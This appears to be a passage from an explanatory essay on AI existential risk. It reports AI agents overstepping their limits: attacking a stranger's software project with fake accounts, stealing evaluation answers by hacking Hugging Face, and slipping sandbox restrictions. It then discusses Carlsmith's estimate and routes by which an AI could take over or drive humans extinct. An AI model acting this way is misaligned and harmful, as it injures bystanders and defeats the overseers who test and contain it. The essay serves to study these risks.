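A similar incident at AISI in July is harder to blame on the set-up, because AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the stranger into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this did no real-world harm.

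Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation with Mythos 5, adding more and more evidence that the model's target was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they asked the model directly, it increasingly acknowledged that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds. Yet even with 16 pieces of evidence, it attacked in every run. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it refrained in 22 of 25 runs.

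This gap between judgement and action resembles that of the amoralist, who knows that an act is wrong and does it anyway. Six of the seven models in the comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any written reasoning about harm. So a model that can recognise harm won't necessarily take it into account while working on something else.

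The evidence again suggests that Mythos 5 was intent on completing its assigned task. It was still trying to solve the exercise, and nothing indicates that it was trying to hurt the stranger or gain anything for itself. The same is true of another case AISI describes, in which an error had made a test impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

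Even if these explanations are correct, an agent that will attack strangers to finish an exercise could do great harm if given a larger task, whether or not it had goals of its own. After the incidents came to light, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", and it kept that rating for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating.

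### OpenAI's agents and the pause in training

In the best-known incident, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. InternetUA reports that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. LeCun blamed leaky containment, and the containment did fail. Better containment would have stopped the agents from stealing the answers, but it would not have made them less inclined to try.

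This looks like zeal for a good score, which isn't quite the same as zeal for the task. Developers run such an evaluation to find out what a system can do, and stolen answers hide that. An agent that puts its score ahead of the work has a slightly wrong goal, like the labyrinth robot. Such a goal can matter beyond the test, because Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

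Agents had been getting round restrictions on their internet access for months before that. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, traced such activity back to at least March and linked some of it to groups of agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. The agents also tried three times to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government website.

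The agents' aims seem to have been mundane. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) found that they had searched for prescription statistics, trade figures and data about universities. When they struggled to get this information, they used outside services to get around their sandbox's limits. One posted on a public wiki to ask for health data and ways to retrieve it. This suggests that the agents were persistently pursuing a research task in a sandbox that had gaps. The evidence is weaker than Anthropic's transcripts because the investigators had only the public traces the agents left, some of which have disappeared.

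OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. With these changes, the company responded to the episode as a failure of containment. The changes don't explain why the model used its access. The access alone doesn't explain this either, because the internet would be equally useful to a model that wanted to look up an answer and to one that wanted to escape.

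## From power-seeking AI to human extinction

The agents that broke into companies in 2026 did limited damage, and none gained lasting control over people. The argument for extinction needs two more steps. A system that seeks power has to prevail over everyone who tries to stop it, and then people have to die out.

### Carlsmith's estimate

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the route to catastrophe into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

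| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
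| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%.

Because the result is a product, it changes in proportion to the probability of each premise. Raising the third premise from 40% to 80% doubles the result to 10.3%, and cutting it to 10% lowers the result to 1.3%. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and can hack real networks, so the first two premises look much more likely than they did in 2021. If both are certain and the others are unchanged, the result is 9.9%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. He says his best guess moves between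 1% and 10%, partly "depending on my mood".

Multiplying probabilities along a long chain of premises can also give too low a result. Someone reluctant to call anything certain might give 90% to each of ten premises that are all in fact true, and the product would be only 35%. Carlsmith tried to avoid this by compressing his argument into three premises, which again gave about 5%, but he admits that he was already used to the original numbers. His method also leaves out catastrophes that don't fit the premises, for which he would add a percentage point or two. On the other hand, he worries that his estimate may be too high because most of the people he discusses AI with are unusually concerned about it.

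### Whether the system would prevail

Carlsmith's fifth premise corresponds to step four of the extinction argument, where the systems prevail. He gives it a probability of only 40%, even assuming that AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. That much damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far less than control of the world would involve.

An AI seeking power would need computing power, money and some way to act in the physical world. It would have to hack systems protected by the defences of its own time, which other AI might help strengthen. Some of what it needed, such as a chip factory costing billions of dollars, would be hard to hide. People would also learn from its failed attempts. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and that people have so far avoided cloning humans. OpenAI's pause in training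 was a small correction of this kind. Such corrections might fail if AI improved faster than people could respond, if safe systems were much less useful than risky ones, or if a system behaved well until some crisis made people easier to defeat.

Grace uses the Manhattan Project to illustrate the gap between one clever system and a whole society. The project employed about 100,000 people and took several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. People would also have AI tools, which would narrow an AI's lead over them. These are good reasons not to expect a single genius machine to take over in a week, but they are weaker against large numbers of copies. If the Manhattan Project took 300,000 person-years of work, a million copies working at human speed could do that much thinking in under four months, though building the factories would still take time.

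Grace also notes that world domination isn't worth the trouble for most goals. Ruling the universe might help someone find romance, for example, but there are much easier ways to do that. Whether taking over would be worthwhile for an AI would depend on how much easier it would be for the AI than for a human.

### Losing control and dying out

Extinction does not appear in any of Carlsmith's six premises. People could be disempowered and still survive, as chimpanzees have. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans even though no single person or government rules the world. People could be in the same position in a world run by many competing AI systems.

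Humans might lose power to AI even without an attack. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues on "gradual disempowerment", in which the economy, government and other systems each drift out of human control. Carlsmith's argument covers only disempowerment that people didn't choose. He thinks it might even be right for people to knowingly share power with AI.

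The probability of extinction by this route is therefore

*P*(extinction) = *P*(disempowerment) × *P*(extinction, given disempowerment).

Carlsmith's original figures give a 5.4% chance of disempowerment. The risk of extinction would be about 1.4% if a quarter of such cases ended in extinction, and about 4.9% if nine in ten did. Most of the debate about AI is about whether people would lose control, so there is much less work on how likely extinction would be if they did. People who expect that probability to be high describe three main ways an AI could cause extinction.

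**Removing a rival.** People might try to switch the AI off or build another AI that could compete with it. Carlsmith notes that killing them could then be useful to the AI even if it felt no hatred. The AI might have advantages in a war, since germs wouldn't harm it, it could keep backup copies, and people might not know where to aim a counter-attack. But people would also have an advantage, because they built the world's infrastructure for their own use. Extinction would also require killing everyone, and a few scattered survivors with no computers would hardly be rivals.

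**Taking resources that people need.** *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Bostrom's observation that human bodies contain useful atoms and that people depend on many more resources around them. Food, land and energy seem more important here than atoms. An AI could deprive people of food by covering farmland with solar panels, even if it had no use for their bodies.

**Side effects of large projects.** Suppose an AI ran its factories on nuclear power, and its power use started at the roughly 20 terawatts people use today and grew by 10% a year. Within about 43 years, the waste heat would equal 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, which would warm the planet about as much as all the carbon dioxide people have emitted. After another 24 years it would reach 10%, probably making most of the world too hot to farm. The AI could prevent this by stopping the growth in time, but it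 would need a reason to do so.

### Whether AI would still need people

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues doubt that AI would win such a contest for resources, or even enter one. They say that one species wipes out another by competing with it for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing its environment. Intelligence doesn't decide the outcome. When plants spread in the Late Devonian, they changed the atmosphere and may have helped to kill three quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

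According to the essay, AI can't yet do any of these things by itself. It doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy, chips and networks. It can't hunt people unless they give it weapons, and its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres they build. Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to protect people because it would see that it needs them, much as people need plants that produce oxygen.

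They concede that if machines ran everything from mining and shipping to power stations and chip factories, a superintelligence might decide that people were superfluous and kill them. They think that much automation is far off, because robotics advances more slowly than software. They also regard each step towards it as a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

A published reply accepts that AI depends on people for now, but argues that companies and governments have strong reasons to automate and hand over control, since those that refuse may fall behind. The danger at the end is the same whether that takes 15 years or 150. The reply adds that an AI might talk people into destroying themselves in a war, or recruit human helpers by promising medical advances. Richards and colleagues had considered that an AI might manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for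 it, and suggested countering this with training and software, as companies do with phishing. But phishing still works on some people, and a superintelligence would be far more persuasive than a scammer.

The essay gives a good reason to think that AI won't deliberately exterminate people soon, since doing so would cut off its own electricity. It is much less reassuring about a fully automated economy. A checkpoint helps only if people recognise it and are willing to stop there, and they may not recognise it because a more automated factory will usually just look like a cheaper one. The comparison with plants is also only partly reassuring, because people can't live without plants but have still cleared about a third of the world's forests. Similarly, an AI that needed technicians for a few thousand sites might protect them without caring what happened to everyone else.

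### Gains from trade

Economics suggests that even an AI with no concern for people might leave them alive. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers an AI so strong that people can neither punish it nor escape. It can take everything they have this year, worth *S*, but it will then get only *s* in each later year, because people will have less reason to produce anything. Or it can tax them and get *T* every year. If it values income next year at a fraction *δ* of income now, it prefers to tax when

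*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10, the AI will tax people if *δ* is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient enough for this. People would survive even if the AI ruled as an autocrat or a slave-owner, so the model describes a way to avoid extinction but not disempowerment.

Thompson finds that people would do better if several AIs each controlled a territory, because people could move to whichever AI took the least, and this would restrain the others. People would be weaker if an AI had only one chance to take what they had, but they could still refuse to produce more than they needed to live on unless it paid them in advance. Thompson says the worst outcome requires that people cannot punish the AI and have nowhere else to go, and that the AI is impatient.

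This leaves out the possibility that the AI no longer needs people. Suppose it could replace them with robots that produced 60 a year from the same land. Then *s* is 60 and the condition becomes 40*δ* ≥ 60, which cannot hold because *δ* is less than 1. For an AI with a *δ* of 0.9, taxing people forever is worth 400 and replacing them is worth 640. Patience protected people in the original example, but here it makes replacing them more attractive.

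Thompson discusses a self-sufficient AI and suggests that people could pay it to limit the harm it does. If the AI could make everything it wanted, it isn't clear what they would pay it with.

Thompson also points out that an AI could be better than people at everything and still gain by leaving dull work to them, because it would have better uses for its computing power. But gains from trade don't guarantee that a worker will produce enough to cover the cost of staying alive. Horses could still pull a plough after tractors arrived, but their work was often worth less than their feed. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

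### Living alongside a stronger party

A more general argument for survival comes from ecology and game theory. Agents with conflicting goals often settle into an arrangement in which neither destroys the other. Some cooperate, as gelada monkeys and wolves do in Ethiopia. The monkeys let wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. Other agents avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do. Most ignore each other, as people and plankton do.

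Fighting also tends to take more resources as it goes on, because desperate opponents hit back. A more capable AI could attack people using fewer resources, but it could also use fewer to avoid or cooperate with them. Supporters of this argument conclude that greater capability by itself is no reason to expect a worse outcome.

Each of these arrangements depends on conditions that an AI might outgrow. Wolves leave young geladas alone because they gain more from the monkeys' company than from eating them. Jellyfish live where few people want to build. The stronger party's indifference is safe only as long as its projects don't destroy what the weaker one needs, and many large animals died out after humans moved into their habitat. Greater capability usually makes those projects bigger, as the difference between a village's fields and a modern city shows. Counting peaceful relationships is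 also misleading, because most are between species that want different things, whereas AI and people both use land, electricity and metals.

If an AI didn't need people and had nothing to fear from them, the benefits of cooperation and the risks of conflict would give it little reason to spare them. People might still survive if its projects happened to leave them enough room, or if it cared about them a little.

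Even slight concern for people might be enough to keep an AI from causing human extinction. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. An AI that could collect the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone, so it would do that even if it cared about people only very slightly. Horses survived after tractors replaced them partly because people like them. But while an AI was still confined to Earth, it would have to give up a much larger share of its resources to spare everyone. It might also satisfy a slight concern by keeping a few thousand people in a reserve, which would prevent extinction but not the deaths of nearly everyone.

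Several AI systems might also keep one another in check, as the rival lords around the infant Henry VI did. This works best if at least one of the systems cares about people or profits from protecting them. Otherwise the systems might make deals that harm people, as rival human powers have often divided up land without consulting the animals on it. Carlsmith suggests that AIs with quite different goals might work together against people.

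### What surveys of experts show

Nobody can observe how often superintelligence causes human extinction, so researchers have asked people to estimate how likely it is. The table lists the most recent results first.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Mean or spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 AI models, November 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | Middle 90%: 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Audience before an event at Harvard, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 40% to 60% | Mean 50.5% |
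| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | Mean 34%, range 5% to 95% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | Mean 16.2% |

The 2023 figures come from a survey of 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Some questions had several versions, which were randomly assigned. For the version in the table, respondents estimated how likely it was that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or cause a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. For example, five answers of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63% would produce this median and mean.

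All four surveys combine extinction with disempowerment, so none gives a figure for extinction alone. One of the AI safety leaders put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. A 2022 forecasting tournament included a separate question about extinction. The median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions, and 3% among AI experts.

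Small changes in wording can change the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI, the median was 5%, but it was 10% when they asked about the same outcomes caused by people's inability to control AI. The second question covers only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes, so its probability can't be higher than the first. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share of researchers who gave at least 10% ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites 38%, at the low end of that range, for a question that asked about "extremely bad" outcomes and assumed AI would outperform people at every task.

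Who answers matters even more. People who work on AI safety usually chose the field because they think the danger is serious. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives self-selection as one likely reason the audience's estimates were so much higher than the researchers'. It also mentions slightly different wording, a choice of ranges instead of free answers, and two years of progress in AI.

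The researchers in the 2023 survey were less self-selected, but only 15% of those invited took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the result didn't come from worried people being more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that activists didn't skew the survey, but it also suggests that many answers involved little analysis. Some people may say 5% when they only mean "unlikely".

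Well-known individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for Yampolskiy, and warns that people mean different things by "doom". It gives Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives it as 50%. Such lists often give 10% to 25% for Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, but he was estimating the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, which needn't mean extinction.

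These numbers are people's beliefs. A weather forecaster who says there is a 5% chance of rain can check whether it rains on about five of every hundred such days, but nobody can check an estimate of extinction this way. Accuracy on other questions is only weak evidence that a forecaster is right about extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly accurate about AI scores on tests of AI research skills. Three quarters of the same respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes, but predicting next year's test scores is very different from predicting those outcomes.

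Adding more respondents would measure opinion more precisely but would not correct an error they all shared. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), for example, 241 models answered the same question as the researchers, and their estimates were much closer together. But language models learn from much the same writing, probably including reports of these surveys, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent respondents would be.

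AI Impacts treats the researchers' answers as rough guesses. It thinks they are still useful because they refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and because governments have to act on some guess about the future, even an unstated one.
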